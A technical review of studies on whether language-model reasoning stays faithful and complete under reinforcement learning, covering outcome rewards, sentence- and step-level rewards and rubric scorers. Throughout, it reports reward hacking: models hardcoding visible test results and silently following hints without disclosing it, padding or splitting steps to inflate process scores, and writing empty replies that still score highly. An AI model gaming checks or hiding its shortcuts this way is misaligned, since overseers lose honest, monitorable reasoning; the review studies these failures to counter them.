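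Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express a similar idea through information theory. They call reasoning sufficient if the answer has low entropy once the reasoning is known, and complete if the question then adds almost no information about the answer. They call it necessary if changing it changes the answer. They note that the three properties are logically independent. In these terms, SR is closer to a test of completeness, with an outside reader in place of the original model.

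### What training on answers alone did

Yu and colleagues applied both measures before and after reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had no previous training of this kind. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 types of puzzle with programs that score the answers. They selected 40, mostly ones on which the model had some success but could still improve. They trained on 20,000 examples of each task using GRPO, with eight rollouts per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and a reward that depended only on the answer.

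Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Each measure rose or stayed level on the remaining tasks, so outcome reward did not damage the reasoning everywhere. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to finish with higher ones, with a rank correlation between initial and final scores of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Some of the resulting reasoning skipped almost every step. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by making each row, column and block contain every digit once, then gave an answer without writing any deductions. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, it wrote only one sentence of reasoning, that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell.

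To test whether such reasoning contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that when both scores were low, the model had usually learned the task without needing the reasoning.

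The result fits how GRPO assigns credit, since careful and empty reasoning receive the same reward when both end in the right answer. The collapse does not seem to be explained by the division by length in GRPO's original formula, though that division could also favour short text. Yu and colleagues repeated the training on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes this division, and obtained the same empty text for futoshiki and sudoku.

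Only tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points showed consistent gains in both measures of reasoning, SR and CIR. Among tasks with smaller gains in accuracy, SR fell on 63%. Across all tasks, changes in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in SR and 0.17 with changes in CIR. The correlation with CIR was not statistically significant.

The hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, follow this pattern. Outcome-only training on them raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The effect also varied between models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks. SR generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter version, but CIR still finished near zero on some tasks. Llama 3.2-3B also had low scores during training, and its reasoning on futoshiki shrank to the prompt's placeholder text,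 "reasoning process here". These results cover a narrow range of model sizes and mostly artificial puzzles, so they do not establish how often the same thing happens in frontier models.

Jia and colleagues observed a related failure when the question contained a shortcut. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. Under outcome reward, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, but its reasoning seldom mentioned the guess. Accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score a model would get by always copying the guess. In a code-repair task, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to hardcode the results of the visible tests, but its reasoning almost never revealed this.

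How the training algorithm uses the reward also affects whether models disclose their shortcuts. Jia and colleagues kept the same outcome reward but let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. The models still took shortcuts but disclosed them much more often.

Other experiments found an improvement under outcome reward, at least at first. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers and correct format. They measured monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. Another model judged whether hints had influenced the answers, and the score was the share of influenced answers it correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. The score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first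 300 steps, depending on the training data, and changed by between −0.04 and 0.09 over the next 500. Training on a mixture of subjects, or on tasks with explicit instructions to follow, gave the largest gains.

These gains are compatible with the results for CIR. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the model attended more to the question, while attention from the answer back to the reasoning tended to fall. Their hints were part of the question, so a model could become easier to monitor on this test without relying more on its reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the scores tracked the results of a more direct test, in which the researchers changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. Both models had also learned to write long reasoning before the experiment began, unlike the models in Yu and colleagues' study.

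### Expert examples and direct rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including sudoku, futoshiki and several kinds of matrix manipulation. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then trained it with outcome reward as usual.

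| Expert solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples made a substantial difference, and 64 gave nearly all the benefit for CIR. Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert solutions and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets. Part of that gain may come from methods the small model learned from o3-mini, so it does not show that better reasoning scores alone make a model more accurate.

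The second remedy needs no expert solutions. It adds one of the measures to the outcome reward:

r = r_outcome + α · SR, or r = r_outcome + β · CIR

To reduce computation, Yu and colleagues measured CIR at only ten points in each rollout, and used four rollouts per question instead of eight when rewarding SR. Weights of α = 1 and β = 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome reward alone. In three further runs with β = 0.8, accuracy was again similar by the end, although the model trained with only the outcome reward learned faster at the start. On tasks where the model began with almost no correct answers, the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, since they provide no information about how to solve the problem.

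The four pen rollouts from the earlier discussion of GRPO show what the SR reward can change. Rollout A is complete, B skips from 96 to the answer, C makes a subtraction error and answers 8, and D answers 9 although its arithmetic gives 7.9. Suppose the second model follows the written calculations and uses the question only where a step is missing. It can then reach the same number with and without the question for A, C and D. It needs the question to finish B's calculation, so B's SR is 0.

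| Rollout | Outcome reward | SR | Total | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.58 | +1 |

Training would now discourage the skipped steps in B instead of reinforcing them. But B scores no better than C, which has the wrong answer, and D scores as well as A. SR compares the second model's two replies with each other, not with the first model's answer, so a separate consistency score is needed to catch the mismatch in D.

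A model could also earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, because the second model would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter measure that also deletes any paraphrase of the question before the second model reads the text. SR still improved on this measure, so copying does not explain the whole gain. The reasoning also contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations, although its vocabulary became less varied.

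Responses with more steps still sometimes contained incorrect ones. In one printed example, a model trained with the CIR reward had to count the ones in a binary number, but it wrote out a number with 8 ones and reported 16. A model trained with the SR reward calculated that two ways of rearranging a string each needed 10 swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two were equal.

### Limits of the two measures

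Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Yu and colleagues illustrate improved reasoning on MATH with a problem that asks for the area of the region between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with area 4.5. The trained model describes it as a triangle with base 6 and height 1.5, which happens to have the same area. The geometry is false, but a reader could still follow the reasoning to the correct answer, and the model may well have depended on it.

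CIR also depends on where in the text the model finds its answer. If a model completes its derivation in the first fifth of the reasoning and spends the rest checking it, only that first fifth contributes to CIR. If the answer's probability is 0.1 before that point and 0.9 after, CIR is about 0.11. This is below the 0.15 that Yu and colleagues used to mark a low score, even though the model may have depended fully on the derivation. When CIR serves as a reward, a model could in principle raise it by padding the text before the decisive step.

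Redundant reasoning causes a similar problem for tests that delete steps. If a model has several independent routes to the answer, removing a step from one of them may change nothing, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that genuine reasoning can then appear to play no part in the answer. Cutting reasoning can also exaggerate how much it matters. In an experiment on answering questions from retrieved documents, *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. The model scored 44.7% with no documents or reasoning, so part of the drop probably came from interrupting a fixed output format rather than from losing the reasoning.

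CIR also cannot identify which step mattered, because cutting the text at a step removes everything after it too (*LIFT*, 2025). *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes this from deleting a single step, which tests whether that step is necessary. Neither method can test a step that the model never wrote.

Tests similar to CIR have agreed poorly with other evidence of faithfulness, which gives further reason for caution. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several automatic tests with labels for individual pieces of reasoning. On logic questions, agreement between the labels and tests that make the model answer early ranged from −0.15 to 0.13 across four models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. The first acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the second in 54.3%, but a measure based on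 hiding the reasoning gave the second model the higher faithfulness score. CIR differs from both tests because it averages over many cuts, but it relies on the same kind of intervention.

SR has a different weakness, which matters more for skipped steps. If the reasoning about pens ends with "81 working pens to share among 9 schools", the second model can do the division itself, with or without the question, and SR is 1. Yu and colleagues therefore call the measure permissive. Reasoning can score high without including every necessary step, while they take a low score as a sign that the reasoning is vague. But reasoning that refers back to the question ("now apply the third operation") can also score low, even if it is clear to a reader who has the question. If the second model finds no answer with or without the question, its replies match, and the published formula would count the reasoning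 as sufficient.

Changing the second model is unlikely to help if the replacement is just as capable of filling gaps. GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same results as GPT-4o-mini, with a correlation of 0.97 between the changes in SR that the two measured. Models also overrate completeness when prompted to judge it directly. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct mathematical solutions, and three models still rated the completeness of the remaining reasoning at about 3 out of 4 on average. A weaker judge, or one given a list of the steps the solution needs, would be less able to fill in what the model left out.

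## Rewards and penalties for the steps a model writes

Rewarding SR lowers the advantage of every token in rollout B to −1 because B skips two calculations. This includes the tokens in the correct line 12 × 8 = 96. With a step-level reward, a program instead splits the chain of thought into steps, a judge scores each step, and the program applies each score only to that step's tokens. The training algorithm then updates the model in the usual way.

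### From steps to tokens

Researchers split chains of thought into steps at the ends of sentences, at words such as "so" and "wait", at blank lines, or at markers such as "Step 3" that they tell the model to write. The model can move any of these boundaries by changing how it writes. Li and colleagues instead use chunks of about 350 tokens, which are harder to manipulate but can end in the middle of a calculation.

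In some tasks the steps are actions with a clear beginning and end. The model in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) keeps a list of evidence and can add, delete or link items. If it adds a bad item and then makes a useful deletion, the tokens of the addition can get a negative advantage and those of the deletion a positive one. The method compares each action only with actions of the same type in the group.

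A penalty on one step changes what the model does from that point on. Lowering the probability of "96 − 15 = 72" after "12 × 8 = 96" raises the total probability of the other continuations, one of which is "96 − 15 = 81". Unlike a penalty on the whole of rollout C, this does not penalise the correct multiplication.

### Scaling credit and blame by sentence

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions that require facts from several documents. One such question might be "When did the writer of 'Crazy Little Thing Called Love' die?" The evidence is two statements, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. For some questions, a document with a necessary fact is missing, so the correct response is "I don't know".

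Each sentence of the reasoning counts as a step. A judge, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, receives the evidence and gives a sentence V = 1 if the sentence contains meaningful reasoning that the evidence strictly supports. Otherwise V = 0. The judge's instructions also require a 0 for sentences that add no information or only announce a plan. The training algorithm then multiplies the advantage of every token in the sentence by M:

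M = (1 − α)V + α, if the rollout's advantage is positive

M = (1 − α)(1 − V) + α, if the rollout's advantage is zero or negative

The constant α sets the fraction of credit that an unsupported sentence keeps in a good rollout, and the fraction of blame that a supported sentence keeps in a bad one. With α = 0.25, each keeps a quarter. With α = 1, the method has no effect. Gui and colleagues obtained their best results with α = 0, which removes that credit and blame.

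For example, suppose that in the pen problem α is 0 and the evidence consists of the three correct lines (12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 = 81 and 81 ÷ 9 = 9). The formula defines M only for reasoning sentences, so we assume in the table that the answer keeps its ordinary advantage.

| Rollout | Text | Ordinary advantage | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 × 8 = 96 | −1.73 | 0 |
| C | 96 − 15 = 72 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
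| C | 72 ÷ 9 = 8 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| C | Answer: 8 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| D | 12 × 8 = 96 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| D | 96 − 15 = 71 | +0.58 | 0 |
| D | 71 ÷ 9 ≈ 7.9 | +0.58 | 0 |
| D | Answer: 9 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the penalty from C cancelled the credit that the shared opening received from the other three rollouts. That penalty is now gone, so training reinforces the correct multiplication. Training no longer reinforces the false subtraction in D, but does not penalise it either. The answer 9 still gets full credit despite contradicting the line before it.

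M only scales the ordinary advantage, which is zero on problems that the model always gets right, so it does not correct unsupported reasoning on those problems.

Gui and colleagues combine this scaling with a new outcome reward. Let x₀ be the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training, and y₀ the share that it answered wrongly. A correct response earns +y₀, a wrong answer earns −x₀, and a needless "I don't know" earns 0. If x₀ is 0.60 and y₀ is 0.16, guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.60 / 0.76, or about 79%. The exact values of x₀ and y₀ affect the advantages only in groups with a needless refusal. Other groups have at most two different rewards, which standardise to the same advantages whatever x₀ and y₀ are.

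The results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions, show that each half of the method needs the other:

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an ordinary outcome reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new outcome reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With sentence scaling only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Sentence scaling alone lowered correctness by five percentage points. The full method halved the number of wrong answers on this model but did not increase correctness. On Llama 3.1 8B it improved both, with 84.3% correct and 9.8% wrong, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% for GRPO.

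The share of supported sentences in Qwen's rollouts rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but the training rewarded supported sentences. A test on mathematics problems, which the model had not trained on, is more informative. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, a judge compared each sentence with a reference solution and found support for 52.3% of them, against 45.2% after GRPO. Accuracy was 53.6%, against 46.6% after GRPO. The model wrote 2,098 sentences, against 3,191 after GRPO. Its share of supported sentences was higher because it wrote fewer unsupported ones, although it also wrote fewer supported ones (1,098 against 1,441).

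Gui and colleagues' theoretical goal is reasoning that uses exactly the facts in the evidence set, but their judge tests only whether each written sentence has support. A rollout that omits a necessary fact can therefore still pass on every sentence. The method also needs training data that lists the evidence for each question. The extra judging increased computation by 13.7%.

### Rewarding each sentence directly

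*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, by Nie, Deng and colleagues, describes a separate method called FaithRL, which trains small models to answer questions from a supplied text. A checker called HHEM-2.1 classifies each sentence of the reasoning as supported or unsupported by the text. If the final answer is right, tokens in supported sentences get +1 and tokens in unsupported sentences get −1, before any deductions for repetition. If the answer is wrong, all tokens get −1, even those in supported sentences.

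A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all tokens in the group. Suppose all the answers in a group are right and 90% of the tokens belong to supported sentences. The average reward is 0.8, so supported tokens get an advantage of +0.2 and unsupported ones get −1.8. Unlike Gui and colleagues' scaling rule, this method can correct bad reasoning on problems that the model always gets right.

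Nie and colleagues argue that such reasoning is harmful even when the answer is correct. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on unsupported sentences from rollouts with correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 59% of them wrongly, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 49% wrongly. These rates describe a worst case, because GPT-5.2 was told to write misleading questions and the researchers kept only the one that led to the most errors out of every five.

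The other half of the method is resampling. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program keeps the text before it and has the model continue from there, which gives two rollouts with the same beginning and different endings. If the original earns R and the new one earns R′, the shared beginning receives (R + R′) / 2 on average. Relative to that average, the old ending receives −(R′ − R) / 2 and the new ending +(R′ − R) / 2. With R = −1 and R′ = 1, the beginning gets 0, the old ending −1 and the new ending +1. The comparison acts as a step-level reward even though the program gives each rollout only one reward.

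The new ending scored higher in 83% of cases for the DeepSeek model and 66% for Qwen3-1.7B. When it scores lower, the comparison favours the old ending, which includes the sentence that triggered the resampling. For the DeepSeek model, 61% of new endings still contained unsupported claims, compared with 88% of the originals.

Resampling was essential to the results. The supplied text supported 79.8% of the DeepSeek model's answers with the full method, 77.3% after GRPO, and 67.2% with direct sentence rewards and no resampling. The full method also scored 62.3 for agreement with the reference answers, compared with 38.7 for GRPO, but GRPO was a weak baseline here, since the untrained model had scored 44.9. On Qwen3-1.7B the gain over GRPO was smaller, from 69.9 to 73.7.

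The reasoning also improved. Among the DeepSeek model's correct answers to questions about news articles, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Its training rollouts averaged 337 tokens, compared with 1,027 under GRPO. Resampling saves some tokens by reusing the beginning of a rollout, but it occurred in only 17% of cases, so most of the difference probably comes from shorter reasoning. It is unclear from the sentence scores whether the model dropped filler or necessary steps.

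### Protecting the work before the first error

Steps that follow a mistake, such as the division in rollout C, are hard to score separately. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls their correctness ill-defined, so it labels the solution up to each step instead and counts that part as correct only if it contains no errors. The judge therefore has to find the first error.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, build a training method on this idea. They examined 3,000 wrong rollouts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the steps. They also used 30 competition problems to test whether these beginnings were useful. On eight of the problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but reached the right answer when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt. Restarting gave the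 model up to 32 new attempts from each failed one, so the extra attempts may explain some of these successes.

The model writes its solution as "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. If the final answer is wrong, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scores the steps, and the first score below 0.8 marks the first error. Each token then receives a value v:

v = 1 in a rollout with a correct answer

v = α before the first error in a rollout with a wrong answer

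v = 0 everywhere else

The standard setting is α = 0.5. A token's advantage is v minus the group average, where each rollout contributes the mean value of its tokens. Liu and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which can inflate the advantages.

If the three steps of rollout C are equally long and only the first is correct, the mean value of C is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The other three rollouts about pens have correct answers and a value of 1, so the group average is 0.79. The multiplication in C gets an advantage of 0.50 − 0.79 = −0.29, and the rest of C gets −0.79. The correct step is still penalised, though less than the error. For a model that had already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raised such negative advantages to zero. For models without that training, leaving them negative worked better.

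The method has a larger effect when every rollout fails. If all four were like C, GRPO would give every token an advantage of zero. Under this method, the multiplication would get +0.33 and the faulty remainder −0.17, so the model could learn from a problem it had never solved. Liu and colleagues analyse an extreme case mathematically, in which a problem has H steps, two options at each step and only one correct path. The expected number of rollouts the model needs grows at least in proportion to 2ᴴ / H under outcome reward, but at most in proportion to H log H under their reward. With 20 steps, about one random attempt in a million succeeds, but half of all attempts get the first step right. The proof assumes that the judge always finds the first error.

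None of this applies to rollouts with a correct answer. The false subtraction in D gets the same +0.21 as the correct one in A, and so does the jump to the answer in B. The method makes better use of failed rollouts but does not discourage a model from reaching right answers by bad reasoning.

Liu and colleagues report accuracy averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. Their "mixed" baseline averages the step scores into one number per rollout and combines it with the outcome reward.

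| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | Mixed | Protected beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The mixed reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, which suggests that step scores help less when every token in a rollout receives the average step score. Removing the division by the standard deviation accounts for 0.3 to 0.4 points of the new method's gain, leaving 1.0 to 1.5 points. On Qwen3-4B-Base, results were nearly the same for α from 0.3 to 0.7, but average accuracy fell to 33.0% at 0.9, where a good beginning earned almost as much reward as a right answer.

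### How errors in the scores reach the model

The effect of a wrong step score depends on how the training method uses it. In the method of Nie and colleagues, if the checker wrongly flags a sentence in a correct rollout, the sentence's reward changes from +1 to −1, so training discourages a good sentence. Human annotators checked the reasoning in 200 responses and found that 86% of the sentences the checker flagged were unsupported, and that it flagged 83% of all unsupported sentences. Replacing the checker with Qwen3-8B reduced the share of supported answers from 91.5% to 83.4% on one model and from 79.8% to 76.4% on another. The choice of checker therefore mattered more on these models than many differences between training methods.

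Gui and colleagues' rule limits the damage from wrong judgements. At α = 0, each token gets either its ordinary advantage or zero. A wrong judgement can leave a bad sentence's advantage unchanged or set a good sentence's advantage to zero, but it cannot make a positive advantage negative.

An unsupported step can easily pass unnoticed, as it does in an example that Gui and colleagues present as fully valid. The model must name the song by the rapper Coolio that is on a greatest-hits album and samples Stevie Wonder. According to the source, the album has songs from three earlier albums, including *Gangsta's Paradise*. The model concludes that the song of that name must be on the greatest-hits album. This is the expected answer, but the source does not list which songs were taken from *Gangsta's Paradise*.

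On 1,700 wrong solutions in which annotators had marked the first mistake, Liu and colleagues' judge found the exact step in 63.2% of cases. It stopped too early in 25.0%, stopped too late in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%. Stopping too early leaves some correct steps unprotected, so they receive blame as they would under an outcome reward. If the judge finds no error, the method protects no steps. Only stopping too late rewards a wrong step, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, the judge stopped too late twice as often, in 14.6% of cases.

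Some errors are systematic, so they do not average out over many rollouts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that process reward models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these models can also give high scores to wrong solutions that read well. To correct for this, the paper subtracts the average score of the wrong rollouts in a group from each of their scores. Three wrong rollouts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 then get +0.1, 0 and −0.1, which sum to zero, so the wrong rollouts as a group no longer gain reward from fluent writing.

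*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) includes a baseline that scores steps by sampling continuations. This method avoids a learned judge but adds random noise. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.18. Measuring a step's contribution requires subtracting one such estimate from another, which raises the standard error to about 0.25. A step that raises the model's chance of success by 10 percentage points can therefore easily appear to lower it.

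### Earning step rewards without reasoning better

A model in training can also raise its step scores by changing how it writes. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported early cases in which models wrote nonsense or unnecessary steps to exploit a process reward model. Its remedies limit individual scores and bound the total reward.

Adding up step scores rewards a model for writing more of whichever kind of step scores best. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained this way used more steps to discuss the problem and fewer to try to solve it, because an attempt could be wrong. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest step score, so extra safe steps no longer make up for a bad one.

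Rewarding the share of correct steps creates a different problem, because a model can raise its score by splitting correct work into smaller steps. A solution with one wrong step out of three scores 67%, but splitting the correct work into nine steps raises the score to 90%. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed this kind of splitting in training. Under another version of its reward, models put the whole solution into one step, which scored 1 out of 1. Using a single step makes it harder to see whether the model left anything out.

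Liu and colleagues also saw models split their steps. If a long step contains an error near its end, none of the step earns a reward. Dividing it into short steps places most of its text before the first error, where it earns a reward. In one example, a model took 26 steps to solve a problem that another version solved in four. To counter this, Liu and colleagues withheld the reward from the end of each correct beginning, over as many tokens as the question contains. Newly split steps tend to fall in this unrewarded stretch. The change stopped the growth in the number of steps and raised average accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%.

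The step rewards used by Nie and colleagues encouraged the model to pad its answers with true but useless sentences. In one example they give, the model was asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It identified the directors as Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, then repeated this many times, often adding that it "aligns with" the information provided. The supplied text supports nearly all of these sentences, so the checker would reward them.

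The information-gain penalty compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the checker has approved the new sentence, the program subtracts 0.2 × L from that sentence's reward. L is the number of sentences so far, including the new one, that have matched the same earlier sentence. The first repetition earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth and later ones earn nothing. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

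An earlier version counted all similar sentences, not just repeated matches to one of them. It often penalised long reasoning more heavily, including steps that returned to the same subject for a good reason. The final version is gentler but leaves a loophole, because if each new sentence is most similar to the one just before it, L stays at 1 and every repetition earns 0.8. Training still discourages these repetitions when the group average is above 0.8, since their advantage is then negative.

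Removing the penalty lowered the share of supported answers on the DeepSeek model from 79.8% to 77.9% and agreement with the reference answers from 62.3 to 61.1. These effects are small, especially for support, which varied by about one point between runs. The penalty also cannot supply steps missing from padded reasoning. The reasoning about the two films includes the dates 1921 for Colpi and 1955 for Lam but no comparison of them. Removing the repetitions would shorten it, and each remaining sentence could still earn +1, but the comparison needed to answer the question would still be missing.

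## Detecting steps that are missing

A judge that scores written steps has nothing to score where a step is missing. In rollout B of the pen problem, the only calculation, 12 × 8 = 96, is correct. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common ways to combine step scores into a score for a whole solution: taking the average or taking the lowest. Rollout B gets a perfect score either way.

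| Rollout | Scores of the written steps | Average | Lowest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1/3 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1/3 |

The step scores mark every step after the first error as wrong. Coverage here is the number of correct calculations out of the three required. B has the same average step score as A and a higher one than C, which attempted all three calculations. Only coverage distinguishes A from B, and computing it requires a list of the required steps.

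A judge can also detect the gap by scoring the line "so the answer is 9" as a step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding text, and 9 does not follow from 96 alone. This works only if the judge doesn't fill in the missing work itself.

Process reward models available in early 2025 were poor at noticing gaps in reasoning. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter correct solutions so that they lacked a necessary condition or premise. On a 100-point scale for detecting the resulting errors, 14 open process reward models averaged 54.4 and humans scored 81.6. The same models averaged 95.3 at accepting alternative correct solutions, but those solutions contained no errors, so a model that approved everything would have done well.

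A language model trained on step scores alone can stop producing solutions. In *Stop Summation*, some models eventually replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all, and the process reward model still gave these replies high scores. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. Checking the final answer on about a tenth of the training problems kept the main runs stable.

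### Coverage and padding

One simple method is to score missing steps as zero and add up the rest. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), a check that returns nothing receives no process reward. With a sum, rollout A would get 3 and B would get 1. But a sum also rewards padding, so the reward definition has to include which steps count.

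Even with such a list, a model can raise its coverage by writing down everything that might be on it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues measured this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), on a task where a program can compute the right reasons exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. The true score combined recall (the share of necessary features that the model cited) with precision (the share of cited features that were relevant).

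When the reward measured only recall, a form of coverage, the final reward was 0.974, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. The model had learned to cite more features, an average of 7.4 instead of 6.1. Training on the true score raised that score to 0.871, averaged over two runs. In a second implementation, training on recall also did worse than training on the true score, by 0.122. For a similar reward, the size of the loss varied considerably between implementations, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

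A reward can discourage padding by counting irrelevant items against the model. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to check factual claims, divides the number of correct pieces of evidence the model cites by the number of pieces in either the model's list or the reference list. If the reference has two pieces and the model cites both plus two irrelevant ones, it gets 2/4. This is harder to apply to mathematics, where a correct solution can include useful explanation or checks that wouldn't be on a list of required steps.

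The list of required steps can come from a rubric written for the problem, from fixed rules of the subject, or from a reference solution. These sources differ in how much they depend on a solution taking a particular route.

### A rubric for each problem

Mang and colleagues' Rubric Reward Model scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. The rubrics target the types of unsound reasoning that the team classified, including miracle steps.

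Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote the rubrics. Its instructions forbid separate criteria for particular methods and vague terms such as "rigor". Each criterion has to describe something a grader can observe, such as "Correctly writes the distance formula". The instructions include a rubric for proving that four given points form a square:

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| States the goal and a strategy | 1 |
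| Verifies enough properties to establish that the shape is a square | 6 |
| Connects those properties to the conclusion | 3 |

A student may use side lengths, angles or diagonals to prove that a shape is a square. Showing only that the four sides are equal does not earn full marks, because the shape could still be a rhombus that is not a square. A student who calculates lengths and slopes, then states the conclusion without saying what they establish, loses marks in the last part. The rubric can therefore penalise a missing step without prescribing the method.

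In the second stage, Gemini scored its own solutions and the small model's against these rubrics. Mang and colleagues checked 1,320 of the scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low. They balanced the examples so that low, medium and high scores were all well represented.

Finally, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base to read a problem, its rubric and a solution, then write an analysis and a score. The model first imitated Gemini's gradings and then learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

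R = 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10

If Gemini scored a solution 4 and the scorer predicted 7, the scorer's reward was 0.7. The reinforcement learning stage made the scores more accurate and more consistent between runs.

For the pen problem, a rubric might give 2 points for finding the total, 3 for accounting for the faulty pens, 3 for sharing out the correct number and 2 for an answer that follows from the working. Rollout A would get 10, and B and D would get 2 each. C would get 4, for its total and for an answer consistent with its arithmetic. C's wrong answer would score higher than B's unexplained correct answer, which could not happen with an outcome reward.

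### How well the scorer finds unsound solutions

Mang and colleagues compared how well their Rubric Reward Model and two alternatives flagged unsound solutions. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged solutions that were unsound with the share of unsound solutions that were flagged. The Rubric Reward Model scored 0.693. Qwen3-4B, given a description of the six types of fault but no rubric, scored 0.549, and ReasonFlux-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, scored 0.381.

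These results are based on the threshold that worked best for each scoring model. For the Rubric Reward Model, this meant flagging every solution below full marks. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that scored 10 out of 10 had unsound reasoning, compared with 98.2% of those that scored 0.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the rubrics, because the Rubric Reward Model had learned from Gemini's gradings and the alternatives had not. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that having Gemini score every step without a rubric would take about 200 calls per problem. Having Gemini grade whole solutions without a rubric would be a test that needs fewer calls. This should be manageable, since Gemini already graded whole solutions with a rubric to produce the training data.

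### Results of training on rubric scores

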